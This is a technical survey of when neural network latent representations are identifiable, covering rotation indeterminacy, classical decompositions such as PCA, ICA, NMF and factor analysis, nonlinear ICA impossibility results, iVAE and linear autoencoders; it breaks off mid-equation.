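# Identifiability and interpretability of neural network latent representations under parameter restrictions

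## Latent representations, identifiability and the classical decompositions

A neural network turns an input into an output through one or more hidden layers. A hidden layer's vector of values for a given input is the network's latent representation of that input, and each entry is a latent variable, or latent. People often interpret latents as a description of the input. For example, biologists look for cell processes in the latents of networks trained on microscope images, and interpretability researchers look for concepts in the latents of language models. Both groups assume that the latents reflect the data and are not an accident of one training run. Statisticians call this property identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, up to a stated set of harmless changes.

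### A small autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a hidden layer. Take one with three measurements $x=(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ and two latents $z=(z_1,z_2)$. Its encoder computes

$$z_j=\sigma(w_{j1}x_1+w_{j2}x_2+w_{j3}x_3+b_j),\qquad j=1,2,$$

and its decoder turns the latents back into an estimate of the input,

$$\hat x_i=v_{i1}z_1+v_{i2}z_2+c_i,\qquad i=1,2,3.$$

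In matrix form, $z=\sigma(Wx+b)$ and $\hat x=Vz+c$. The entries of $W$ and $V$ are the weights, and the entries of $b$ and $c$ are the bias terms, which shift the weighted sums and are unrelated to statistical or social bias. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. If $\sigma(t)=t$, the autoencoder is linear. A common alternative is the ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts all 17 weights and biases to minimize the average of $\|x-\hat x\|^2$.

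That error depends on $z$ only through $\hat x$. In the ReLU version, doubling the first row of $W$ and $b_1$ while halving the first column of $V$ doubles the latent $z_1$ but leaves $\hat x$ unchanged for every input. An indeterminacy is a change like this one, which alters the latents and weights but not the fit to the data. Doubling only changes the units of $z_1$, but other indeterminacies mix the latents with one another, which changes what $z_1$ represents. A parameter restriction is a constraint or penalty on the weights or biases, such as fixing the biases at zero or forbidding negative weights. In practice, we need to know which indeterminacies a given restriction removes.

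### What it means to be identifiable

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. The model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions, so that $P_{\theta_1}=P_{\theta_2}$ implies $\theta_1=\theta_2$. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with two coins. The first lands heads with probability $\theta$, so the long-run frequency of heads determines $\theta$. The second is a computer simulation that draws a hidden Gaussian number and reports heads if the number is at least zero. Its probability of heads depends only on the ratio of the Gaussian's mean to its standard deviation. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation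 of 4, and more flips cannot distinguish them. Neural networks are generally non-identifiable, like the simulated coin. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) contrasts logistic regression, which is identifiable, with a one-layer network on the same single input, which is not.

For latents, the definition has to be somewhat looser, because training minimises a loss that may not be a likelihood, and because we care more about the representation than the parameters. Let $f_\theta$ be the function from inputs to latents. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) define the representation as identifiable up to a group $\mathcal H$ of transformations if, for any two parameter settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that minimise the expected loss over the true data distribution, some $h$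 in $\mathcal H$ gives $f_\theta=h\circ f_{\theta'}$. (Their full definition also allows a mismatch of size $\epsilon$.) This assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real training has neither, so experiments are still needed to check how well a theorem of this form holds in practice.

The strength of such an identifiability claim depends mostly on the group $\mathcal H$. A smaller group makes the claim stronger and lets a reader infer more from the latents.

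| Two optimal runs agree up to | Formula | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| any invertible map | $z'=h(z)$ | which inputs have the same latents and which differ |
| an affine map | $z'=Az+a$, $A$ invertible | also straight lines, parallels, and which sets of inputs a flat boundary separates |
| a linear map | $z'=Az$ | also the position of zero |
| a rotation or reflection | $z'=Qz$, $Q^\top Q=I$ | also lengths, distances and angles |
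| a signed permutation | $z'_i=\pm z_{\pi(i)}$ | also each single coordinate, apart from its sign and its place in the list |

Individual coordinates are interpretable only in the last row. A rotation preserves all the geometry, but it can mix several underlying variables into each coordinate. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. Let $u_1$ be the cup's position and $u_2$ the knife's, and suppose the robot has learned the rotated latents $z_1=(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and $z_2=(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$. These latents retain all the information about both positions, but if the robot's controller raises $z_1$ by one unit and holds $z_2$ fixed, the cup and the knife each move by 0.71.

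Two further groups don't fit cleanly into the ranking but also keep coordinates readable. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) illustrates them with an electrical circuit that has temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$. The latents $(2T,-R,0.5I,3V)$ match the true quantities up to order and scale, and the latents $(\tanh T,R^3,\sqrt[3]{I},\sinh V)$ match them up to a separate invertible function for each. In both cases an engineer can point to the coordinate that tracks the current. After a general linear map, every coordinate mixes all four quantities, so finding the current takes a regression on examples with measured current.

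How small the group of possible transformations needs to be depends on how the latents are used. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) treats a task as safe if its result is the same under every transformation that the model does not rule out. An unknown rotation does not change the result of a search for an image's nearest neighbours, but it can change the result of editing one latent to alter one attribute.

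### Weights, latents and true variables

Latents can be identifiable even when the weights are not. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in all the data. An encoder with weight 1 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$ produces the same latents as an encoder with the two weights swapped.

Theorems about weights also tend to start from a different assumption, that the network's whole input-output function is known, and characterize which weights could have produced it. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of parameters that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling neurons, as in the doubling example. But they also construct networks from which no neuron can be removed and whose weights can still vary in other ways without changing the function. For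 networks without bias terms and with a generic polynomial activation of high enough degree, *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) shows that the function determines the weights up to neuron order unless some neuron is inactive or duplicates another.

When the function fixes the weights in this sense, it also fixes the latents, because the weights compute them. The exception for redundant neurons is large in practice. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a network has more neurons than its function needs, two versions can compute exactly the same function while their hidden-layer patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated.

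Nelson and colleagues call a representation statistically identifiable if independent optimal runs agree up to $\mathcal H$, and structurally identifiable if every optimal run recovers, up to $\mathcal H$, the variables $u$ that generated the data. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, since two runs that both match $u$ must match each other. The converse is false. For example, fitting a straight line to unlimited data from a curve gives the same slope every time but doesn't recover the curve. A structural claim therefore needs an assumption about how the data were generated, which is often impossible to check without already knowing $u$.

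(The vocabulary is not settled. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use "statistical identifiability" for recovering the latent factors, as opposed to the causal graph that links them.)

### Four classical decompositions

Long before deep learning, statisticians had methods that express data as combinations of a few latent variables, and they worked out in some detail what each method leaves undetermined about those variables. These methods are useful targets because, if a restricted network provably learns the same latents as one of them, the method's identifiability guarantee and its remaining ambiguities both apply to the network's latents.

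Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the centred data vary most, then the orthogonal direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the latents are the data's coordinates along them. PCA requires only orthogonal directions and uncorrelated coordinates, not a model of how the data arose. If the variances along the directions all differ, each direction is determined up to sign. If two variances are equal, the corresponding directions can be rotated freely within the plane they span. If the goal is only the best reconstruction from two latents, the axes are less constrained, because any pair that spans the plane of the first two directions works equally well.

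Factor analysis models the data as $x=Bu+\text{noise}$, where the factors $u$ are uncorrelated Gaussians with variance one and the noise is independent across measurements. For any rotation $P$, $Bu=(BP)(P^\top u)$, and the rotated factors $P^\top u$ have the same Gaussian distribution as $u$, so the data cannot determine the rotation. The factors cannot be rescaled, because the model fixes their variances. Hyvärinen and colleagues add a counting argument that with $n$ measurements and $n$ factors, there are $n^2$ unknown weights but the covariances give only about $n^2/2$ equations. One remedy, which Moran and Aragam review, is to restrict $B$, in the same way that one can restrict the weights of a decoder. An analyst can require $B$ to be lower triangular with a positive diagonal, or assume that each factor has at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone.

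Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the model $x=Au$, with an invertible matrix $A$, no noise, and statistically independent components $u_i$, at most one of which may be Gaussian. The name is slightly misleading, since the factors in Gaussian factor analysis are also independent; it is non-Gaussianity that makes the components identifiable in ICA. A sum of independent variables is, loosely, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements recovers the components up to order, sign and scale. ICA can also be applied to the output of another method. If two runs of a network agree up to a linear map, whitening the latents (making them uncorrelated, with variance one) reduces the disagreement to a rotation, and ICA, where its assumptions hold, reduces the rotation to a signed permutation. These results require linear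 mixing, because independence alone does not identify the components under an arbitrary nonlinear mixing.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative data $X$, with one row per observation, by a product $ZD$ of two non-negative matrices. Each observation becomes a sum of parts, the rows of $D$, in amounts given by $Z$, and no part can cancel another. The product never determines the order or positive scale of the parts, and it often leaves the parts themselves ambiguous. For example, if every entry of $Z$ is strictly positive, we can subtract a small multiple $t$ of its first column from its second and add $t$ times the second row of $D$ to the first row. Both matrices stay non-negative and the product does not change, but the parts do. Non-negativity alone therefore does not guarantee uniqueness. That needs a further condition such as separability, which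 Moran and Aragam relate to the anchor measurements of factor analysis.

### Scoring recovery

When an experimenter has generated the data and so knows $u$, the usual score for learned latents is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true variable with a different learned latent, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1d\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl|\mathrm{corr}(u_i,z_{\pi(i)})\bigr|.$$

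Suppose the true variables $u_1$ and $u_2$ are uncorrelated with variance one, and the learned latents are $z_1=u_1+0.5u_2$ and $z_2=0.5u_1+u_2$. Each latent has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.89$ with the true variable that has the larger coefficient and about 0.45 with the other. The better pairing of latents with true variables gives an MCC of 0.89. The latents $(-u_2,3u_1)$ would score 1, because the MCC does not depend on order, sign or scale.

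The robot's latents mix cup and knife as much as a rotation can, yet they still score 0.71, the lowest score possible for any rotation of two such variables. The useful part of the scale therefore starts above zero, and Joshi and colleagues show that correlations among the true variables can raise a mixed representation's score further. Definitions of the score also vary. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which evaluates features for interpretability, matches each concept with the feature that correlates with it best, so two concepts can share one feature.

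### Four views of a network's latents

Researchers have drawn four lessons from this. Some stress that the latents are undetermined without restrictions, since a flexible enough decoder can undo almost any invertible change to them. Others reply that restricting the parameters determines the latents. In the right setting, removing the bias terms, forbidding negative weights, penalising large weights or cutting connections makes the latents those of PCA, NMF or another known decomposition. A third group points out that trained networks already agree up to a simple transformation, with no restriction imposed for that purpose. Nelson and colleagues support this with both theorems and measurements. A fourth group relies on sparsity to pick out the features. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, which has many latents but lets only a few be active at once. Zheng and colleagues use a different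 kind of sparsity. They rotate the latents until the measurements depend on as few of them as possible, and prove that under their assumptions this recovers the true variables up to a signed permutation.

These positions contradict each other less than they may seem to, because they concern different models and different groups $\mathcal H$. They differ on whether agreement between runs, or a high MCC on synthetic data, is good evidence that a network has found the variables behind real data. They also differ on whether a determined representation is therefore interpretable. PCA gives some reason to doubt that it is, since its directions are unique whenever the variances differ, but the first component can easily be a mixture of all the measured variables.

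## Why a network's latents are not determined by its data

The view that latents are undetermined without restrictions rests on a simple substitution. Let $f$ be a decoder and $m$ any invertible map of the latent space to itself. Replace every latent vector $z$ with $m(z)$, and replace the decoder with $f\circ m^{-1}$, which first undoes $m$ and then applies $f$:

$$(f\circ m^{-1})(m(z))=f(z).$$

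If we apply an invertible map $m$ to a network's latents and have the decoder undo $m$ first, every output stays the same. (In an autoencoder, the encoder $g$ also changes, to $m\circ g$.) Suppose a network describes pictures of a dot by the dot's width $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$. Another network can use the latents $z_1$ and $z_2+z_1^2$ if its decoder starts by subtracting the square of the first latent from the second. The two networks reconstruct every picture identically, so we cannot determine which pair of latents is right by collecting more pictures.

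Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a transformation $m$ from one model's latents to another's an indeterminacy transformation if both models give the same distribution of observations. If the models have decoders $f_a$ and $f_b$, then $m$ is $f_b^{-1}\circ f_a$, which decodes a latent vector with the first model and then finds the latent vector from which the second model produces the same output. This assumes that a decoder never gives the same output for two different latent vectors, and that all the decoders have the same range of outputs. If two laboratories fit the same model to the same data and both decode the latent vector $(1,0)$, they will generally get different observations, because the meaning of a latent vector is specific to each fit.

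The argument holds only if the decoder can represent $f\circ m^{-1}$, and not every decoder can. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) contrasts two extremes. In probabilistic PCA, a Gaussian factor model with a linear decoder and equal noise in every measurement, the only indeterminacies are rotations. In deep latent variable models in general, the indeterminacies include any smooth map with a smooth inverse. A real network of fixed size falls between these extremes.

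### Rotated Gaussian latents

Specifying the distribution of the latents rules out some of these maps. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has a prior distribution over its latents, usually independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, and its decoder turns draws from the prior into data. For each input, the encoder approximates the posterior, which is the distribution of the latents given that input. Because the prior is fixed, $m$ has to preserve it. A rotation preserves the Gaussian prior, but adding $z_1^2$ to $z_2$ doesn't, because it makes the second latent depend on the first.

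Take two standard Gaussian latents $u=(u_1,u_2)$, a linear decoder $B$ with no noise and no bias terms, and a rotation $P$ of about 53 degrees:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad BP=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&-1.6\\1.4&-0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The decoder $B$ turns the latents $(1,0)$ into the data point $(2,1)$. The decoder $BP$ turns the rotated latents $P^\top u=(0.6,-0.8)$ into the same point. Over the whole population, both decoders produce a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

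$$BB^\top=(BP)(BP)^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and the mean and covariance determine a Gaussian completely. Someone reading the weights of $B$ would conclude that the second latent affects only the second measurement. Someone reading $BP$ would conclude that it acts mainly on the first measurement, and in the opposite direction.

A factor analyst could make the latents unique by requiring a lower triangular decoder with a positive diagonal, which selects $B$. But Moran and Aragam point out that this rule ties the first latent to whichever measurement is listed first, so the latents depend on the order of the measurements. If we list $x_2$ before $x_1$, the same rule gives $x_2=\sqrt2\,z_1$ and $x_1=\sqrt2\,z_1+\sqrt2\,z_2$, and the first latent becomes $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$, an equal mixture of the old latents.

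Deeper decoders have the same problem, because they can apply the inverse rotation as their first operation. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that a model with an unrestricted decoder and the same prior for every observation is unidentifiable, whatever that prior is. Training a VAE fits the distribution of the data, which by itself guarantees nothing about the latents that the encoder assigns to each input.

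### Independence does not identify nonlinear latents

Linear ICA avoids the rotation problem because independent non-Gaussian components stop being independent when we rotate them. It would be natural to expect the same of a nonlinear model $x=f(u)$ with independent components $u_i$ and an arbitrary smooth invertible $f$. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why this fails, using a construction that Darmois gave in 1952. For two measurements, define

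$$g(x_1,x_2)=P(X_2<x_2\mid X_1=x_1).$$

If $x_1$ is a child's age and $x_2$ the child's height, then $g$ is the child's height percentile among children of the same age. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every age, so age and height percentile are independent latents, and together they determine both measurements. Height and the child's age percentile among children of the same height are also independent latents that determine both measurements. The second pair is not a relabelling of the first, because two children of the same age but different heights have the same value for one latent in the first pair and generally for neither in the second.

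Instead of age or height, we can start from almost any smooth function of the two measurements and construct a second latent that is independent of it. Almost any function of the data could therefore be an "independent component". We can also reshape each latent with an increasing function until it has whatever distribution we like, so even knowing the exact distributions of the true components would not help us identify them. The weaker assumption that they are non-Gaussian doesn't help either.

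Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction slightly in 1999, and their result became the standard reference for the failure of nonlinear ICA. The result applies when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. In a time series, the components must be independent of each other at every time lag, which gives many more constraints than a single cross-section of ages and heights. Hyvärinen and colleagues review several proofs that such constraints can identify nonlinear components, up to a separate function of each.

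### The theorem and experiment of Locatello and colleagues

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile been trying to learn disentangled representations, in which a change in one true factor (say, an object's colour) changes only one latent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general from unlabelled data. For any two or more independent latents with a density, they show that there are infinitely many invertible maps $h$ such that $h(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere

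$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_j}\neq0\quad\text{for all }i,j.$$

Changing any one latent in $z$ then changes every latent in $h(z)$.

For Gaussian latents, $h$ can be a rotation. Uniform latents on a square lack this symmetry, so we first convert each one to a Gaussian, then rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. This takes the point $(0.5,0.9)$ to about $(0.18,0.82)$. Over the whole square, the new latents are again independent and uniform, and each depends on both of the old ones. Suppose a method has found the latents $z$ perfectly. The same data could have come from a model whose true latents are $h(z)$, and relative to that model, the latents it found are completely entangled. Since the method uses only the data, it must fail for at least one of the two models.

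In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues tested the leading methods of the time, VAEs with an extra penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained six methods on seven image data sets with known factors, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, and scored the resulting 12,000-plus models on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, and a run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

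A user without labels also has to pick out a good model. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relation between disentanglement and quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error. They then used labels to choose settings that scored well in one run, and compared a new run with those settings to a randomly chosen model. The new run did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the measure stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and 54.9% when the measure changed too, which is not much better than chance.

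As intended, stronger penalties made latents sampled from the encoder's distribution less correlated with one another. But people normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and for all but one of the methods, stronger penalties generally made the means more correlated. Representations with higher disentanglement scores also didn't reliably help a classifier learn from fewer examples.

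The theorem does not necessarily explain the experimental results. Non-identifiability predicts that different seeds will give different latents, but so does imperfect optimisation, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two. The theorem is also about arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that the theorem ignores any structure in real data, and that a network might naturally settle on $z$ instead of $h(z)$. A preference of this kind that comes from the architecture or training method is called an inductive bias. It can make runs agree on one solution, but that solution matches the true factors only if the data have the structure the bias favours. Locatello and colleagues therefore conclude that assumptions about the model are not enough without assumptions about the data.

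### Setting the biases to zero

Removing the bias terms does not by itself solve the problem. The rotation example above has no biases, and a linear autoencoder without them still allows any invertible mixing of its latents. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give a nonlinear example with a single neuron. Their network predicts an output from a measured input $x$ and a latent input $z$, which takes a new value for each observation. For example, $x$ could be a patient's blood pressure, $z$ the patient's unrecorded stress level, and the output the response to a treatment. With an input weight of one and zero biases, the network computes

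$$f(x,z;W)=\max\{W(x+z),\ \alpha W(x+z)\},\qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

This activation is a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. For any non-zero number $C$, let

$$\hat W=\frac{W}{C},\qquad \hat z=(C-1)x+Cz.$$

Then $x+\hat z=C(x+z)$, so $\hat W(x+\hat z)=W(x+z)$ and the output is unchanged. For example, if $W=2$, $x=3$ and $z=1$, the weighted sum is 8. Setting $C=0.5$ gives $\hat W=4$ and $\hat z=-1$. The weighted sum is still 8, but the same patient now has low instead of high stress.

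An obvious objection is that the second solution violates the model's assumptions. Stress is supposed to be independent of blood pressure, but $\hat z$ contains $x$. However, putting a Gaussian prior on the latents does not enforce this independence if we look for the single most probable combination of weights and latents. The prior density is higher for smaller latents, and the altered latents have mean square

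$$(1-C)^2\,E[x^2]+C^2\sigma_z^2,$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the true ones. With $E[x^2]=3$, $\sigma_z^2=1$ and $C=0.75$, this is 0.75, which is less than the true latents' 1. Each new observation adds to the wrong solution's advantage, while any penalty from the prior on $W$ is paid only once. Yacoby and colleagues prove that when $E[x^2]>\sigma_z^2$, a whole range of values of $C$ just below 1 becomes more probable than the truth as the data grow, for any bounded prior on $W$.

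The wrong solution also predicts badly for new patients. The network has to draw their $z$ from the prior, and these draws don't compensate for a weight that is a third too large the way the latents did during training.

Fitting the weights and latents jointly causes the non-identifiability here. Averaging over all values of $z$ would distinguish $W$ from $W/C$, because a larger weight changes the distribution of outputs at a given $x$. But Yacoby and colleagues find that approximating this average is about as difficult in practice as joint fitting. They get better results on synthetic and real data by changing the training objective to explicitly enforce the prior and the independence of $z$ from $x$.

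### Unknown factors behind known weights

Even knowing the decoder exactly does not always determine the latents. In the factor model $x=Bu+\text{noise}$, suppose we know $B$ and the noise variances and have ruled out rotations. With $p$ measurements and $m$ factors, each observation has $p$ known values but $p+m$ unknown ones, the $m$ factors and a noise term for each measurement. Psychologists have argued about the consequences since the 1920s, when Wilson reviewed Spearman's book on general intelligence and noted that many different constructed factors could serve as Spearman's $g$. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) reviews this history and connects it to generative neural networks.

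For a single factor $u$ with variance one, let $\hat u=E(u\mid x)$ be the best estimate from the measurements, and let $R^2$ be its squared correlation with $u$. The estimate has variance $R^2$, so it varies less than the factor itself. To make up the difference, draw a random number $s$ with variance one that has nothing to do with the data, and define

$$u'=\hat u+\sqrt{1-R^2}\,s,\qquad u''=\hat u-\sqrt{1-R^2}\,s.$$

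Both versions have variance one and the same relation to $x$ as the true factor, so they satisfy every assumption of the model. Their correlation is $R^2-(1-R^2)=2R^2-1$, which is the lowest possible between two valid versions of the factor (Guttman's criterion). If $R^2=0.9$, any two versions correlate at 0.8 or more. If $R^2=0.5$, the minimum is zero, even though each version has a correlation of 0.71 with the best estimate. Two researchers could then give the same people uncorrelated "intelligence" scores, and both sets of scores would fit the model.

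Taking more measurements of each person would help, but adding more people would not. Suppose every measurement has variance one and a weight of 0.5 on the factor. Then $R^2=p/(p+3)$, which gives the following values.

| Measurements of the factor | $R^2$ | Correlation of $\hat u$ with $u$ | Minimum correlation between two valid versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
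| 297 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes in general as $p$ grows to infinity, if the number of factors stays finite, each factor affects a fixed share of the measurements, and the non-zero weights do not shrink towards zero relative to the noise. A short questionnaire is far from this limit, but data with thousands of pixels or genes may be close to it. Peeters also notes that forcing the weights to be sparse makes the factors less determinate, because fewer measurements carry information about each one. In the example above, if 11 independent factors divide the 297 measurements equally, each has 27 and its $R^2$ drops back to 0.90.

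The statistician David Bartholomew argued that this indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, and that reporting the posterior distribution resolves it. Peeters agrees that the uncertainty should be reported, but replies that the best estimate still doesn't behave like the factor the model postulates. For neural networks, the more important point is perhaps that $\hat u$ is unique. An encoder's latents, like $\hat u$, are functions of the input, so the indeterminacy limits how closely they can match the variables behind the data but doesn't make two optimal runs disagree. Statistical identifiability can therefore hold here without structural identifiability.

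### Posterior collapse

At $R^2=0$, the measurements contain no information about the factor, and its posterior is the same as its prior for every input. VAE researchers call this posterior collapse. It often happens with very flexible decoders, and many of them attribute it to the optimisation or to the encoder's approximation of the posterior. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, show that it can happen without either. They call a latent non-identifiable at a given parameter setting if the likelihood $p(x\mid z)$ of the data is the same for every value of $z$, and prove that the exact posterior collapses if and only if this is the case. The proof follows from Bayes' rule,

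$$p(z\mid x)\propto p(z)\,p(x\mid z).$$

The posterior equals the prior exactly when the second factor does not depend on $z$.

One of their examples is a VAE that picks one of two clusters, draws a Gaussian point from it, and decodes the point. They consider 5,000 samples from such a model with two well-separated clusters. One best-fitting solution matches the truth, with each fitted cluster corresponding to a real one. In another, the two fitted clusters are identical, and the flexible decoder produces both real clusters from each of them. Both solutions have the same likelihood, but in the second the cluster label carries no information. Better optimisation would not rule out the second solution, because it is already optimal.

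This notion of identifiability differs from agreement between runs. A rotated latent can be highly informative, so preventing posterior collapse does not prevent rotation. Wang and colleagues prevent collapse by building decoders in which different latents always give different distributions of the data. They also accept that a poor approximation to the posterior can cause collapse even when the exact posterior is informative.

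Peeters treats collapse as the extreme case of factor indeterminacy and argues that it should become more likely with depth. In a generative network with several layers of random latents, each higher layer usually has fewer units below it to infer its values from, so the uncertainty accumulates. The argument is a thought experiment, not a measurement, and it does not apply to an encoder whose layers are deterministic functions of the input.

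### Restricting the function or the latent distribution

Apart from the noise in individual observations, all of these ambiguities need two things, a decoder that can absorb a change to the latents and a latent distribution that permits the change. Xi and Bloem-Reddy turn this into a theorem. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of decoders that a model allows and $\mathcal P$ the set of latent distributions. Let $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)$ contain every map of the form $f_b^{-1}\circ f_a$ for two allowed decoders, and let $\mathcal A(\mathcal P)$ contain every invertible map that turns one allowed distribution into another. The model's indeterminacy transformations are exactly

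$$\mathcal A(\mathcal F)\cap\mathcal A(\mathcal P).$$

In factor analysis, $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)$ contains the linear maps and $\mathcal A(\mathcal P)$ contains the maps that preserve a standard Gaussian, so the latents are determined only up to rotations and reflections. ICA has the same linear decoders but different latent distributions, and its latents are determined up to reordering and rescaling. A modeller can reduce the ambiguity by shrinking either $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)$ or $\mathcal A(\mathcal P)$.

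Parameter restrictions shrink $\mathcal A(\mathcal F)$ when they stop the network from representing $f\circ m^{-1}$. Removing the biases doesn't do this for every $m$. A much stronger restriction is to use as many latents as measurements and make the $i$-th output depend only on the first $i$ latents and increase with the $i$-th. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that with a fixed latent distribution of positive density, this removes every indeterminacy, even though the decoder can be highly nonlinear. The drawback, as with the triangular matrix, is that the latents depend on the order of the measurements. Less drastic restrictions on nonlinear decoders limit their connections or their Jacobians.

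The other remedy is to restrict the latent distribution, as in the best-known example, the identifiable VAE (iVAE) of Khemakhem and colleagues. It needs an additional observed variable, such as a class label or a time segment, that changes the distributions of the latents but not the decoder. Suppose two independent Gaussian latents both have variance 1 in one segment, but variances 1 and 4 in the next. A 45-degree rotation leaves them independent in the first segment but gives them a covariance of magnitude 1.5 in the second, which rules out the rotation. In general, with $n$ latents whose distributions each have $k$ changing parameters, the theorem requires $nk+1$ sufficiently different values of the additional variable, or 11 for five latents with changing means and variances. Under some further conditions, the latents are then determined up to their order and a separate transformation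 of each. If the latents are Gaussian and only their means change, they are determined only up to a linear mixture. In a simulation with five latents and 40 segments, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods failed to recover the latents. *I Don't Need u* (2021) points out that the guarantee for the trained network requires unlimited data, an infinitely flexible decoder, an encoder that can represent the true posterior, and training that finds the global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete data after finding an error in the proof.

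## Linear autoencoders and principal component analysis

The case for restricting a network's parameters is clearest for linear autoencoders, because researchers have worked out exactly which latents each restriction allows. A linear autoencoder encodes an input $x$ as $z=W_1x+b_1$ and reconstructs it as $\hat x=W_2z+b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the encoder and decoder and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are their biases. The vector $z$ contains $k$ latents, fewer than the number of measurements in $x$.

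### The principal subspace without the principal directions

Suppose first that the data are centred, so that every measurement has mean zero, and that the network has no biases. If the columns of $X$ are the observations, training minimises

$$\mathcal L(W_1,W_2)=\|X-W_2W_1X\|_F^2,$$

the sum of squared errors over all observations and measurements. The product $W_2W_1$ sends every observation into a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. The closest point to an observation within a given subspace is its orthogonal projection, so the error is the variation outside the subspace. The best subspace contains as much of the variation as possible, which makes it the span of the first $k$ principal directions. If these directions are the columns of $U_k$, an optimal network has $W_2W_1=U_kU_k^\top$.

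This determines the product but not its factors. For any invertible $k\times k$ matrix $G$,

$$(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)=W_2W_1,$$

so the weights $(GW_1,W_2G^{-1})$ have the same loss as $(W_1,W_2)$. The optimal latents are $z=GU_k^\top x$, and $G$ can mix the principal components in any invertible way.

For example, let three measurements have variances 4, 1 and 0.25 along their principal directions, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the first two principal components. A network with latents $p_1+p_2$ and $p_2$ reconstructs the data as well as PCA does, with a mean squared error of 0.25. But its latents have a correlation of 0.45, whereas principal components are uncorrelated. The network's latents are also not ordered by importance. Deleting the second latent without changing the decoder raises the error to 2.25, compared with 1.25 for PCA with one component.

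Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp characterised these minima in 1988. In 1989, Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik extended the analysis to every point where the gradient is zero and showed that the loss has no local minima other than the global ones. Bourlard and Kamp also found that a nonlinear hidden layer can't reduce the error if the decoder is linear, because the reconstructions still lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace (apart from a constant shift). A sigmoid network can at best match PCA, by keeping the sigmoid's inputs so small that it is nearly linear. *Autoencoders reloaded* (Bourlard and Kabil, 2022) describes the original test on 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers each, with five hidden units. Training from the PCA solution could not improve on it, and training from random weights always ended with a higher error.

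Which $G$ a linear network ends up with depends on its starting weights and on the optimiser. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps preserves the matrix $W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top$, so any initial imbalance between encoder and decoder persists. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, show that ordinary training, with finite steps on small batches of data, behaves differently. At an optimal solution, the encoder's gradient is exactly zero for every batch, but the decoder's gradient fluctuates around zero. These fluctuations slowly enlarge the decoder's weights while the latents shrink to compensate. The growth stops only when larger weights would make training unstable, at about

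$$W_2^\top W_2=\frac{2}{\eta\lambda_1}I,$$

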